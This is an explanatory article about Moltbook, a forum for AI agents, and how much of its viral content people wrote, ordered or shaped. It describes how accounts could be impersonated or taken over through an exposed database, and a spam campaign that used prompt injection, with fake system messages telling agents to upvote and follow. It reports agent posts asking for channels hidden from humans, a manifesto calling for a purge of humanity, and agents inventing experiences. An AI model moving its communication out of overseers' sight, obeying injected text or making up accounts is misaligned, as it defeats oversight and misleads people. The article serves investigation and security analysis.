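# Human impersonation and puppeteering behind Moltbook's viral AI-agent posts

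## What Moltbook is and why its first posts caused alarm

Moltbook is an online forum, laid out much like Reddit, whose rules let only AI agents post, comment and vote, while people may only read. The technology entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it in late January 2026, and within days screenshots of its posts had spread widely on other social networks. Agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and asking for places to talk where no human could listen. One post called for humanity's removal. Some prominent people in technology took the posts as an early sign of machines organising themselves. Reporters and security researchers soon showed that a person could write such posts under an agent's name or order an agent to write them, and they traced several of the most shared posts to people. How much of Moltbook the agents produced on their own initiative is still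 disputed.

### Agents and OpenClaw

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model (the technology inside chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to decide on actions and carry them out. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent can go on to open files, run commands, send email or post on a forum. An agent's operator is the person who sets it up, owns it and can instruct it. Moltbook posts usually refer to the operator as "my human".

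Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the developer Peter Steinberger. It was first released in November 2025, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). Steinberger originally named it Clawdbot, but Anthropic thought the name too close to that of its own product, Claude, so he changed it to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. Moltbook takes its name from Moltbot. According to Huamani's Associated Press article *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026), the program runs on the operator's own computer, where it can read and change files, and connects to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal.

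A language model by itself retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw stores an agent's character and memory in plain text files and reloads them each session. According to *Agent workspace*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, AGENTS.md holds its working rules, and MEMORY.md holds its long-term notes. The operator can edit all of these files, but OpenClaw installs starter versions that give the agent a personality even if the operator changes nothing. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* quotes principles from SOUL.md, including "have opinions" and "earn trust through competence". Agents gain new abilities through skills, which are packages of instructions built around a file named SKILL.md.

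The heartbeat is a timer that wakes an agent at intervals to check for things to do, which lets it act when nobody is talking to it. In mid-2026 OpenClaw documented a default interval of thirty minutes, or an hour for operators who connect through certain kinds of Anthropic login. At each beat the software sends the model a standard message telling it to read and follow the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md, and to return a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. Operators can change the interval, limit it to certain hours of the day or switch it off. They can also trigger a heartbeat immediately with a typed command, so a person may have chosen the timing of even a heartbeat post. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that the developers have since replaced the heartbeat with an ordinary scheduled job that operators can edit, but the agents of the launch week used the older arrangement.

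### How an agent joins and posts

Joining took very little work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the procedure on 30 January in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The operator sent the agent a one-line message with a link to Moltbook's SKILL.md, a file containing commands for downloading the rest of the instructions and registering an account through the site's API, the interface that lets other programs send it requests. The agent then sent its operator a "claim link", and the operator posted on X to confirm ownership.

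Registration depends on an API key, a secret code that lets software act on the site as a given account. Claiming an account, which ties it to a known X user, is a separate step, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human operator as optional. The link gives some information about who owns the agent but doesn't show who wrote any particular post.

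Moltbook's web pages have no button for writing a post, so a program has to send the text and the key through the API. In *Best Of Moltbook*, on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called the site "AI-friendly and human-hostile" for this reason, but added that people can always ask their agents to post for them.

After registration, the heartbeat prompts the agent to return to Moltbook regularly. Moltbook's skill includes an item for the agent to add to its own HEARTBEAT.md: if four or more hours have passed since the last visit, fetch another file of instructions from moltbook.com and follow it. With OpenClaw's default timer, the agent does this about every eighth time it wakes. This worried Willison because anyone who controlled moltbook.com, or broke into it, could send new instructions to every agent that followed the routine.

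An agent's instructions determine what it does on each visit. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one routine in full. The agent requests the 25 newest posts, comments on three that interest it, upvotes whatever it finds interesting, and follows any agent whose work it has upvoted several times. Some attempts to post also trigger a test, which gives the agent five minutes to solve an arithmetic problem written in words and disguised with stray symbols. The answer must be given to two decimal places, and ten failures lead to a suspension. The test is based on the idea that a language model reads such garbled text faster than a person does. Moltbook introduced it in February, after the posts that made the site famous.

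Posts appear in topic communities called submolts, after Reddit's subreddits. Agents share practical discoveries in m/todayilearned, and Alexander's favourite was m/blesstheirhearts. Votes from other agents add up to a reputation score called "karma" and help determine what visitors see first.

### What observers thought they saw

Schlicht built the site with his own agent. He bought a small computer, installed OpenClaw on it and named the agent Clawd Clawderberg, a play on the name of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He then described the forum he wanted, and he and the agent had a working version within days, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. He wrote on X that he wanted a place where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind".

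Much of the early content was mundane. When Alexander toured the site in its first days, the most upvoted post was an account of a routine coding job, which other agents praised as "brilliant" and "solid work". The second most upvoted was a post in Chinese about context compression, the process by which an agent condenses its earlier conversation to stay within its memory limit. The post said the agent found its forgetfulness embarrassing and had once registered a second account because it had forgotten the first. Willison singled out instructions for controlling an Android phone remotely as really useful.

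Very little of that spread widely. The posts that did were about the agents themselves. *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans*, Landymore's article for the magazine Futurism, quoted one that read, "I can't tell if I'm experiencing or simulating experiencing." Another, posted under the name Pith, described what it was like to switch language models, and Alexander said he could not have made up anything so creative.

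Moltbook also had a religion, "Crustafarianism", which took its imagery from the crustaceans in OpenClaw's branding and had five tenets, a scripture named the Book of Molt and a website. A man who used the name rk said his agent had started the religion's submolt while he slept. Another agent proclaimed a "Claw Republic" and issued a manifesto for it. To many readers, the agents seemed to be forming a culture without being asked to.

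The calls for privacy worried people more. After one agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", others proposed a language that only agents would understand, and some posts asked for encrypted channels that humans couldn't read. These posts closely matched an existing fear that AI systems might coordinate against their owners. The most lurid text, headed "AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", described humans as a plague. The investor Bryan Johnson shared a screenshot of it and called it "terrifying".

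Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who once led AI at Tesla, called the activity on Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean a period in which AI abilities would grow extremely fast. Elon Musk spoke of "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. But Karpathy soon agreed that the site was "a dumpster fire", admitted that he might have overhyped it and advised people not to run the software on their computers.

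OpenClaw had been a craze among programmers, but Moltbook "broke containment," in the words of a TechCrunch article quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), and reached people who had never heard of OpenClaw. This added to the alarm because these readers saw machines talking about humans behind their backs without seeing the persona files, the instructions from moltbook.com or the operator at the keyboard.

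The agents' training could also explain the subject matter without any deception, since language models learn from enormous quantities of text, including Reddit threads and science fiction. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Huamani that an agent told only to post something on Moltbook would produce what looks like a Reddit comment full of AI clichés. Alexander pointed out that Anthropic had itself reported pairs of Claude models drifting into talk of cosmic bliss when left to converse freely. He also asked his own copy of Claude to take part, and its comments were much like the others on the site. This is decent evidence that agents can write such posts without a person supplying the words, but it doesn't show whether an agent did so in any given case. Alexander himself warned that any particularly interesting post might have started with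 a human.

### From launch to Meta

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives the usual launch date for Moltbook, 28 January, but the earliest posts collected for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) are dated 27 January.

On 31 January the news site 404 Media reported that Moltbook had left its database exposed, which let outsiders post as any agent on the site. Schlicht took the forum offline and cancelled every agent's credentials. The site came back on 3 February after about 44 hours, and operators then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li gives both 31 January and 1 February as the date of the closure, but the later date fits better with a 44-hour outage.

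Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed price. The team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported. Meta hired Schlicht and his business partner Ben Parr, and its spokesperson praised their "always-on directory" for connecting agents, according to Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026). That wording suggests Meta was more interested in a way for agents to find and identify one another than in the forum's conversations. Meta left open whether a consumer product would follow, as The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* noted.

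Moltbook was still running under Meta's ownership in late 2026, long after the scandal and after most of the public had stopped following it. Lai and colleagues collected about 3 million posts and 10.4 million comments made up to 15 June. The October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Giordano De Marzo, Andres Marin and David Garcia, 2026) drew on more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

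### Four degrees of human involvement

Most of what appears on Moltbook is hard to classify as simply human-written or AI-written. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of dangers from advanced AI, told Huamani that the content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and "some kind of middle thing" in which a person steers the topic. Alexander similarly imagined a range of instructions, from "Post about whatever you want" to a finished text for the agent to copy. The middle cases are easier to understand when divided by what the person does and when.

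*Impersonation* is the simplest case. A person writes every word of a post and publishes it under an agent's name, which requires only the account's API key and a way to send a request to the site. A short script can post prepared text at any speed, so volume alone does not rule out impersonation. Alexander argued that people could not be behind everything because the comments arrived too fast for anyone to type, but this applies only to comments typed by hand as they were posted.

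In *puppeteering*, an agent publishes a post because its operator told it to. The operator either gives the agent a subject or supplies the exact words. For example, an operator might type "write something about wanting privacy from humans" and leave the phrasing to the model. The model would write the post, but the idea would come from a human, and a reader couldn't distinguish it from a post the agent had started by itself.

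*Configuration* is a less direct form of control, in which the operator gives the agent standing instructions about its character, interests and rules, in files such as SOUL.md, without ordering any particular post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) goes so far as to say that these files determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. For example, if an operator writes a SOUL.md for a brooding philosopher and the agent later posts about the nature of its existence without being asked, few people would find the topic surprising.

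The last degree, *platform scaffolding*, consists of the topics and habits that Moltbook's instruction file, SKILL.md, suggests to every agent that joins. It involves no individual operator. When thousands of agents take up the same theme in the same week, they may have converged on it independently, or they may all have read the same suggestion. Li therefore separates posts that follow the file's suggestions from the rest.

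These degrees can overlap in a single post, and puppeteering and configuration are the hardest to tell apart. Some of the operators Lai and colleagues interviewed kept giving their agents new material and revised it whenever the output became repetitive. An operator who rewrites a persona file once in January has configured an agent, but one who rewrites it every evening with the next day's posts in mind is close to dictating them.

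## How a person can stand behind an agent's post

Suppose an agent called TidepoolClerk publishes a post titled "Where do I go when the laptop closes?" The text reads, "My human shut me down at midnight and woke me at seven. I have no record of the hours between." A visitor to Moltbook would see the agent's name, the submolt, the title and text, and the votes and replies. People could produce a post like this in at least five ways, and the page would look the same each time. Most of the evidence of which way they used would be outside Moltbook.

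### Posting through the agents' interface

Most directly, a person can write the two sentences and send them to Moltbook without an agent. Anyone can open Moltbook's SKILL.md and send the requests it lists from a terminal, the window in which programmers type commands.

Reece Rogers, a reporter at Wired, posed as an agent on Moltbook in the site's first week. According to Quartz, Rogers had ChatGPT explain the commands for registering a fake agent account and got in with minimal effort. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* gives the account's name as ReeceMolty. Rogers's earnest post about an AI's fear of mortality drew the most engaged replies of anything he posted. Quartz took this as a reason to doubt that bots had written the site's most viral material. One reporter's experience can't settle that, but it does show that lively replies are not evidence that an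 agent wrote the original post. A researcher at the security company Tenable also posed as an agent, and in Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* described finding mostly spam and scams instead of the deep conversations bots were supposed to be having.

A post sent this way leaves almost no trace that an outsider could use. Moltbook receives text and a valid API key, just as it does from a real agent. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking the key doesn't help because a person, a simple script and an autonomous agent can all hold identical credentials, and a valid credential proves only that its holder has it. The one real difference is that no computer holds a record of a model composing the post, and nobody can check for that from the outside.

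The method also works at a scale that seems beyond one person. *When Agents Talk*, a June 2026 study by the company 10a Labs, covered 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first seventeen days. It identified two spam campaigns on 31 January, which produced a combined 7,179 posts through the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman. In a single minute that afternoon, Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts carrying a slogan that included "AI Agents United" and "No more humans". 10a Labs concluded that one operator was probably behind both accounts, though a reader could easily have taken Hackerclaw's posts for the work of thousands of machines acting together.

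### Giving an agent an order

An operator who wants the laptop post can also puppeteer the agent, for example with the message "post something sad about being switched off".

The X user @KookCapitalLLC published screenshots that, according to the Daily Dot, showed how the user had directed a bot to post its plan to "overthrow humanity". The same user said that everything on Moltbook was fake and that it was "just humans posting through the backend". The screenshots instead showed an agent posting an idea that the user had supplied.

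A test for machine writing can miss human involvement. If the agent chose the words, the test would correctly identify a machine as the writer but would not show whose idea the post was.

The operator's order stays in their chat with the agent, in a messaging app or in files on their computer, and Moltbook receives only the resulting post. The post can also appear hours after the order, because an operator can add the request to the agent's HEARTBEAT.md in the morning and let a later heartbeat carry it out. If the operator then shows people the chat from that evening, it will contain no instruction to post, and TidepoolClerk will seem to have thought of the laptop by itself.

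An operator's screenshot that shows an order is therefore fairly good evidence that the operator gave one, although people can fake images. A screenshot without an order proves very little about whether the operator gave one.

### Writing the agent's character

The operator may have written a SOUL.md weeks earlier describing TidepoolClerk as a melancholy clerk who worries about memory, and the agent may then have chosen to post about laptops during an ordinary visit, without being asked. 10a Labs calls this arrangement "delegated agency", in which an automated system carries out a person's standing instructions while also reacting to other agents and to the content the site shows it. *When Agents Talk* notes that the amount of control varies, since some operators write precise directions and others give the agent a lot of discretion.

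An experiment at Columbia University gives some idea of how much the file can change what an agent writes. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, the researchers ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, waking each one about every twenty minutes for a total of roughly 400 sessions per agent. Four of the agents differed from a default control agent only in their SOUL.md. The researchers had told one of these, Oracle, to speak rarely but with certainty, and it averaged 9 words per post or comment, compared with 92 for the control agent and 261 for Explainer. Contrarian, whose persona favoured debate, used about 33 phrases of disagreement per hundred sentences, three times the control agent's rate.

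Other changes had smaller effects on length. When the researchers kept the default persona and changed the language model, the average length ranged from 96 to 216 words. When they changed only AGENTS.md, the file of working rules, it ranged from 66 to 93.

I would not read these figures as a measure of how strongly personas govern agents in general.

 

The experiment shows that an operator can move an agent far from its default behaviour without ordering any individual post. But it lasted only a week and had one agent per persona. The message that woke the persona agents also told them to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", a reminder that the agents in the model comparison didn't get. The researchers measured length, tone and choice of submolt, so the results don't show how often a persona leads an agent to a particular subject.

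The default persona also introduces themes that an agent may write about. The version that the Columbia researchers reproduced begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It later describes the agent as waking up fresh each session, with its files as its memory. Even if an operator never opens SOUL.md, the agent starts each session by reading about becoming someone and about forgetting. If TidepoolClerk was using the default persona, its post would be a natural result, and the theme would have come from OpenClaw's developers.

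Readers of Moltbook can't see any of this. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that the configuration files stay on the private machine or server where the agent runs, and Moltbook gives no access to them. Even if an operator shares SOUL.md, a person may not have written what it says, because an agent with permission to edit the file can change its own persona. The default text includes an instruction to tell the user about such changes. The Columbia researchers withheld this permission so that the personas would stay fixed.

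### Following Moltbook's suggestions

The idea for a post can also come from Moltbook's SKILL.md. If the file included a suggestion that newcomers describe their lives as agents, TidepoolClerk might write the laptop post in response, and its operator might not know about the suggestion.

Much of the file is technical commands, but these can include examples for a model to imitate. In a later copy of the file on skills.cat, the example for the posting command is titled "Hello Moltbook!" and reads "My first post!" When 10a Labs sorted the most heavily discussed posts by subject, introductions from new members were the fifth-largest group, with 85 posts. The example may have prompted some of these, but people also introduce themselves on new forums, and the copy on skills.cat may differ from what agents read in January.

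Unlike a chat log or a persona file, SKILL.md is public, so a researcher can compare its wording with the posts. Finding the right version is difficult because the wording could change from one week to the next; a copy on Tessl encourages agents to fetch the files again at any time to see new features. A match between the file and a post also doesn't rule out human direction, since an operator can read the file and order a post on the same theme.

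### Taking over someone else's agent

For a few days, the person behind a post could also have been a stranger to the agent's operator. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a company that provides ready-made databases. Sites built on Supabase normally include a public key in their web pages. This is safe as long as the database has rules about what each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook's database lacked them.

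The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found that the public key gave access to every agent's secret API key, along with the codes for claiming accounts and the records of who owned each agent, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*. 404 Media verified the exposure and demonstrated it with O'Reilly's permission.

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, independently found the same flaw within minutes of starting to look. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a stranger with an agent's key could post and send private messages as that agent. The exposed accounts included some of the most prominent on the site, such as KingMolt, which had more than 500,000 karma.

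Wiz also found that outsiders could rewrite existing posts without the agent's key. The researchers proved it by replacing the title and text of a live post with a notice about their test. They had first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook closed off the table of agents' keys at 23:29, but posts remained editable until 00:44 the next morning, and the last repair came at 01:00. Wiz's timeline doesn't include the date the exposure began.

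A stranger could therefore have published the laptop post through TidepoolClerk's account while its operator was asleep. The stranger could also have taken an earlier post by the agent, such as one with advice about spreadsheets, and replaced its text with the laptop text. The old replies would still be underneath, and a careful reader might notice that they didn't match the post. An operator who thought to compare the account with the agent's own records could notice a post that the agent had never sent.

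Wiz wrote that the flaw raised questions about the integrity of every post, vote and karma score from the period. The concern is fair, but it doesn't mean takeovers were common. Apart from the researchers' own test, *Hacking Moltbook* identifies no post that an outsider planted or altered.

Strangers can also try to influence an agent without touching its account. Language models sometimes obey instructions hidden in the text they read, a weakness called prompt injection. One of the two spam campaigns of 31 January used it in 1,884 posts, which paired a friendly greeting with fake system messages meant to make other agents upvote and follow the accounts. 10a Labs counted the posts but didn't measure how many agents complied. Closing the database didn't address this weakness, because an agent has to read other accounts' posts to take part.

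### What the platform's checks can establish

Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher named in the test notice, told the Associated Press that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had made a post (Fortune, 2026). At the time, Moltbook's main safeguard was the claim on X. Moltbook then reset every agent's key and, later in February, introduced a puzzle.

The claim on X shows that someone with an X account has accepted an agent as theirs. Moltbook displays the owner's handle on the agent's profile, so reporters can contact that person. The claim does less to limit how many agents one person can have. Wiz found about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, and *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* mentions online reports of agents creating further agents that could pass the check. The owner of a claimed account can also still type a post by hand,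 tell the agent what to post, or write a persona that makes a particular post likely.

Resetting the keys stopped people from using any agent's key they had copied from the database. But the reset couldn't identify posts that strangers had already written or edited, and the database was exposed for part of the week in which Moltbook became famous. The reset also didn't affect what operators did with their own agents.

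Of these measures, only the puzzle was meant to tell people and machines apart. An ordinary CAPTCHA keeps bots off a website with a task that is easy for people and hard for computers. Moltbook's "reverse CAPTCHA" does the opposite with garbled arithmetic problems, and a post stays hidden until Moltbook receives the correct answer. According to the copy of the instructions on skills.cat, administrators and trusted agents don't have to solve the puzzle.

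The weakness of the puzzle is its five-minute limit. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the least time a person needs to complete a written challenge:

$$T_{\text{human}} \ge \frac{L}{R_{\text{read}}} + T_{\text{decide}} + \frac{A}{R_{\text{type}}}$$

Here *L* is the length of the challenge and *A* the length of the answer, both in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. People read about 5 tokens per second, take at least 0.35 seconds to make a choice and type about 0.9 tokens per second. For a puzzle of 60 tokens (about 45 words) and an answer of 5, the minimum time is 12 + 0.35 + 5.6, or about 18 seconds. This excludes time to understand the problem, and the stray symbols would slow anyone down. But a person who took ten times as long would still have two minutes left.

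*When Agents Talk* notes that a person can solve the arithmetic puzzle by hand or with a language model. A correct answer therefore suggests, at most, that whoever sent the post had a model available. The two spam campaigns provide no evidence about how well the puzzle works, because they took place on 31 January, before it existed, when the site barely limited posting. The study's introduction gives the impression that they got past the puzzle, but the study later acknowledges that they came before it.

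The verification challenge can also block real agents. eudaemon_0, one of Moltbook's best-known accounts, made 6,224 comments in eleven days, and 48% of the gaps between them were under five seconds. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes this as strong evidence of automation, yet Moltbook briefly suspended the account for failing a challenge. The Columbia researchers also warned that failed or expired challenges could leave their agents' posts invisible, so an agent's own logs might include activity missing from the public site.

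Xu and colleagues propose a better test with three rounds, each with a tight time limit and a story that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier rounds. It is meant to separate agents from people, who are too slow, and from simple scripts, which can't reason about the text. They concede that a person with capable enough tools could still pass. Even a perfect version would not detect puppeteering, because an agent following its operator's orders is still an agent and would pass. *Autoreflection* calls Moltbook's checks "anti-puppeteering measures", but they can't detect puppeteering either.

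To find out who had the idea for TidepoolClerk's post, an investigator would need the operator's messages to the agent, the persona and heartbeat files as they stood that evening, and a log of what the agent read before it wrote. The operator holds nearly all of this and can edit or delete it before anyone else sees it.

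## Who wrote the posts that went viral

Developers on X raised the first doubts while the alarm was still growing. On Saturday 31 January, the same day Elon Musk wrote about the singularity, a software engineer posting as @0xCygaar pointed out that operators can tell their agents exactly what to post. According to The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?*, the engineer went on to "guarantee" that most of the top posts were people pretending to be AI, since an agent left to itself "just posts random AI slop". On Sunday, @KookCapitalLLC, who had directed a bot to post a plan to overthrow humanity, shared the screenshots.

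The point about instructions was correct and easy to check, but the claim about the top posts was a guess. It rests on the assumption that agents write nothing interesting without human help, and Scott Alexander's trial with his own copy of Claude is evidence against that. Some of the top posts were also dull, including the one that ranked highest in the site's first days, an account of a routine coding job.

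Other doubts rested on Moltbook's security. NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz cited the open API when he argued on X that several widely shared screenshots did not show autonomous behaviour. Reason (2026) quoted an X user called Hedgie, who wrote after news of the exposed database broke that nobody could know how many recent posts came from people who had found the flaw. Both arguments establish that a person could have written any given post, but finding out whether someone did meant checking the posts one at a time.

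### The post Karpathy shared

Andrej Karpathy shared screenshots of the most disputed post with his "takeoff-adjacent" remark. Business Today (2026) quotes its opening: "I've been thinking about something since I started spending serious time here." The writer complained that whenever agents coordinate, "we perform for a public audience", meaning their operators, the platform and anyone reading the feed. The writer proposed giving agents private spaces with end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the people or programs exchanging them can read them. In these spaces, "nobody (not the server, not even the humans)" could follow the conversation.

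The post came from eudaemon_0, the prolific account that Moltbook later suspended for failing a verification puzzle. An X account in the agent's name claimed authorship in a reply to Karpathy. The reply named the agent's operator, who uses the handle @calco_io, and said he could read everything the agent wrote. It said the encryption was meant to protect conversations between the agent and its operator from third parties, much as two people might use Signal. It also credited the agent's rise to the top of Moltbook's leaderboard to "working with my human every step of the way".

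That explanation doesn't fit the original wording well, since "not even the humans" does sound like a wish to shut people out. The reply may describe what the author originally meant, or it may be an attempt to reassure people after the screenshots frightened them. Readers also can't tell whether the model or its operator wrote the reply, because either could have posted from the X account, just as on Moltbook.

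The reply mentioned an app called ClaudeConnect. *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* (2026), Alexander's second survey of the site, reported that Eudaemon's own operator had made the messaging app Eudaemon preferred. This reassured Alexander, who saw little sign of rebellion in the episode and read it as "excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct puppeteering.

Loyalty is a reasonable explanation. An agent that has spent days helping its operator with a messaging app will have notes about that app in its memory files. If its operator then tells it to post something interesting, private messaging between agents is an obvious subject, even if the operator never asks for an advertisement. But the operator could also have typed "post about our app", or written the whole text and posted it under the agent's name. The public evidence fits all of these explanations. The speed of Eudaemon's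 commenting shows that software ran much of the account, but not who wrote this post.

Alexander also suspected that the ClaudeConnect app made Eudaemon unusual. Eudaemon had picked up a distinction between *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (doing good for show) from AI-Noon, an agent whose operator used it for Islamic prayer reminders, and then brought up the two words everywhere. Alexander guessed that ClaudeConnect permanently keeps messages from other agents in the recipient's prompt, the text a model reads before it writes. If he was right, the software caused some of the persistence that made observers suspect a person was behind the posts.

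The operator, posting as CalCo, joked on X that the agent, frustrated when an outage locked it out of Moltbook, had signed in to Twitter and messaged Matt Schlicht. In the joke, CalCo portrayed the agent as acting on its own initiative but didn't say who thought of the encryption post. The statement from the agent's account is still the closest thing to an answer from CalCo's side.

### Peter Girnus's claim

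A second person, the security researcher Peter Girnus, told his large following on X that he had written the manifesto in 20 minutes. Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* repeated the claim with the caveat "if what Girnus claims is true".

Girnus regularly writes first-person fiction about events in the news, and the fact-checking site Lead Stories has examined several examples. Schenk (2026, *Fact Check*) examined his story of losing a fortune on "eleven properties in the metaverse" and listed earlier posts in which he had posed as a vice president at OpenAI and as "Director of National Sentiment Alignment" at the coffee chain Tim Hortons. In April he claimed to have produced the White House Correspondents' Association dinner and wrote that journalists there had taken 147 bottles of wine. When a board member of the association objected,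 Girnus replied that the piece was "satirical fiction" with a "first-person fictional narrator" and called this "a format I write in regularly" (Payne, 2026, *Fact Check*). By October he had also posed as a member of the Nobel Committee (Lead Stories, 2026, *Fact Check*).

Those checks concern other posts, so they don't prove that he invented the Moltbook story. But the story follows the same pattern, with a narrator boasting of his part in something everyone is talking about. The eudaemon_0 account also belonged to someone else. To publish from it, Girnus would have needed its API key, write access to the exposed database or CalCo's help, and Complex reported no evidence that he had any of these. His claim is best read as satire, and it isn't evidence of who wrote the post.

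### Stewart's three screenshots

On 31 January, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote on X that he had looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He said two were "linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps" and the third was "a post that doesn't exist". Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* reproduces his message.

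The links to marketers are good evidence of ownership and motive. Moltbook shows the X handle of an agent's owner, so others could repeat this kind of check. Eudaemon is almost certainly one of the two agents, given its operator's app. Stewart went slightly further when he told The Verge that people seemed to have written some of the viral posts, or at the very least directed them (Field, 2026, *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*). That is a fair suspicion, but an agent may also promote what its owner sells without being asked.

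Some readers objected to calling Eudaemon's post "fake" because the agent had disclosed its connection to the app and the app was real. They had a point, since an advertisement that names its sponsor isn't a hoax. But the disclosure doesn't show whose idea the advertisement was.

The missing post is harder to assess. Anyone can forge a screenshot of a web page in a minute or two, and forgery is the most likely explanation. But Moltbook was slow and hard to search that weekend, and people had trouble finding other well-known posts too. The author or the site could also have removed the post before Stewart looked.

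Stewart's check covered three screenshots, and other agents also wrote about secrecy. One X user tracked down the owner of an agent that had proposed a language for agents only. The user reported that the owner denied prompting the proposal, and that the agent said it only wanted a more efficient way to communicate. The denial is weak evidence because it is second-hand and the owner has an interest in the answer.

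Agents can also pick up this theme from their training data, without a marketer directing them. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026), in Fortune, pointed to science fiction and to the many Reddit users who ask to move a conversation into private messages. The data probably also includes press coverage of a 2017 Facebook experiment in which negotiating bots developed their own shorthand, which newspapers described as a secret language. Dhruv Batra, a researcher on that experiment, called the Moltbook posts "an echo of an echo of an echo". He added that once one bot posts about robot consciousness, every bot that reads the post is more likely to continue the subject.

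The Verge's investigation added little direct evidence of who wrote the posts beyond Stewart's tracing. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found the exposed database, told Field that he too suspected people of scripting some of the most viral posts. But he had not analysed them, and he thought the amount of human writing was "close to impossible to measure".

### How a suspicion became a fact

Stewart wrote that two of the three posts were "linked to" people with something to sell. Within days, many readers were hearing that the posts were fake.

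Platformer's column first says that the posts about private communication "appear to have been promoting commercial services", then says without qualification, a few paragraphs later, that the screenshots Karpathy had quoted "turned out to be fake". 9to5Mac wrote that Stewart had looked into the more widely cited posts "and found that they were fake", directly above a quotation in which he made a narrower claim.

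MIT Technology Review then gave the claim more authority. Its article originally stated that the post Karpathy shared was fake, and that a human pretending to be a bot had written it. The magazine later weakened this considerably, editing the sentence to say only that others had reported the post as fake ("later reported to be fake").

Other outlets had already copied the first version. Business Today reported that MIT Technology Review had "found" that a human impersonating a bot wrote the post, and quoted the original sentence in support. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moltbook’s Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics* said that the post was "later shown to have been authored by a human", although nobody had shown that. Readers who saw the claim in several places might reasonably have thought that several newsrooms had confirmed it, but the retellings involved very little independent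 work.

Li's academic account also departed from what Stewart had said. Li wrote that Stewart had traced several of the most viral screenshots, the ones behind headlines about AI consciousness, to marketers or to posts that did not exist. Stewart's message was about private communication and covered three screenshots. Kahn kept to what Stewart had said, but added that it wasn't clear how much of Moltbook's content was really generated by agents.

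The word "fake" caused some of the confusion because people used it both for forged screenshots of posts that never appeared and for real posts that a person had typed. Some people also used it for posts that a model wrote on an operator's orders. But a post can be false without any human deception. One X user found that his agent, running on a small model called GLM-4.7-Flash, had described a conversation with "its human" that never took place. Alexander nearly believed an agent that said it "used to spend weeks" debating software design, until he remembered that this kind of agent had existed for only a few weeks. A model may well have made up both stories by itself.

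Platformer listed two more fakes among the popular posts about Moltbook on X. In one, an agent appeared to publish its operator's credit card details. The other showed a test requiring 10,000 clicks in under a second, which agents had supposedly devised to keep humans out. At least some people who shared the test meant it as a joke. The column doesn't explain how anyone established that either post was fake.

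### The purge manifesto

The post "AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE" did more than any other to make Moltbook look dangerous, but less is known about who wrote it. Live Science reported in a headline that a social network for AI "threatens a 'total purge' of humanity", but that some experts suspected a hoax. Kahn quoted the first half of the headline, attributing it to "one normally sober science website".

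The sceptics in the Live Science article don't identify the author of the manifesto. Stewart's tracing dealt with other posts. Veronica Hylak, who makes YouTube videos about AI, analysed the forum and concluded that people probably made many of its most sensational posts, but her conclusion wasn't specifically about the manifesto.

An operator could have ordered the manifesto, as @KookCapitalLLC ordered something very similar. A villainous persona file would also be enough to produce it. Alexander found agents that posted only as stock characters, including a pirate called Captain Clawd, and thought it obvious that their operators had given them a "dumb prompt". A manifesto that calls humans a plague is similarly one-dimensional. That makes a persona or an order more likely than an office assistant turning against humans spontaneously, but this is an inference from style, and language models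 can produce melodrama with little prompting.

### The founding of Crustafarianism

There is at least an operator's account of how Crustafarianism began. The operator, rk, says that while he slept, his agent opened a submolt, designed the faith, built its website, wrote its theology and began recruiting. The agent, Memeothy, became the First Prophet. The first 64 agents to join also became prophets and could add verses to the scripture.

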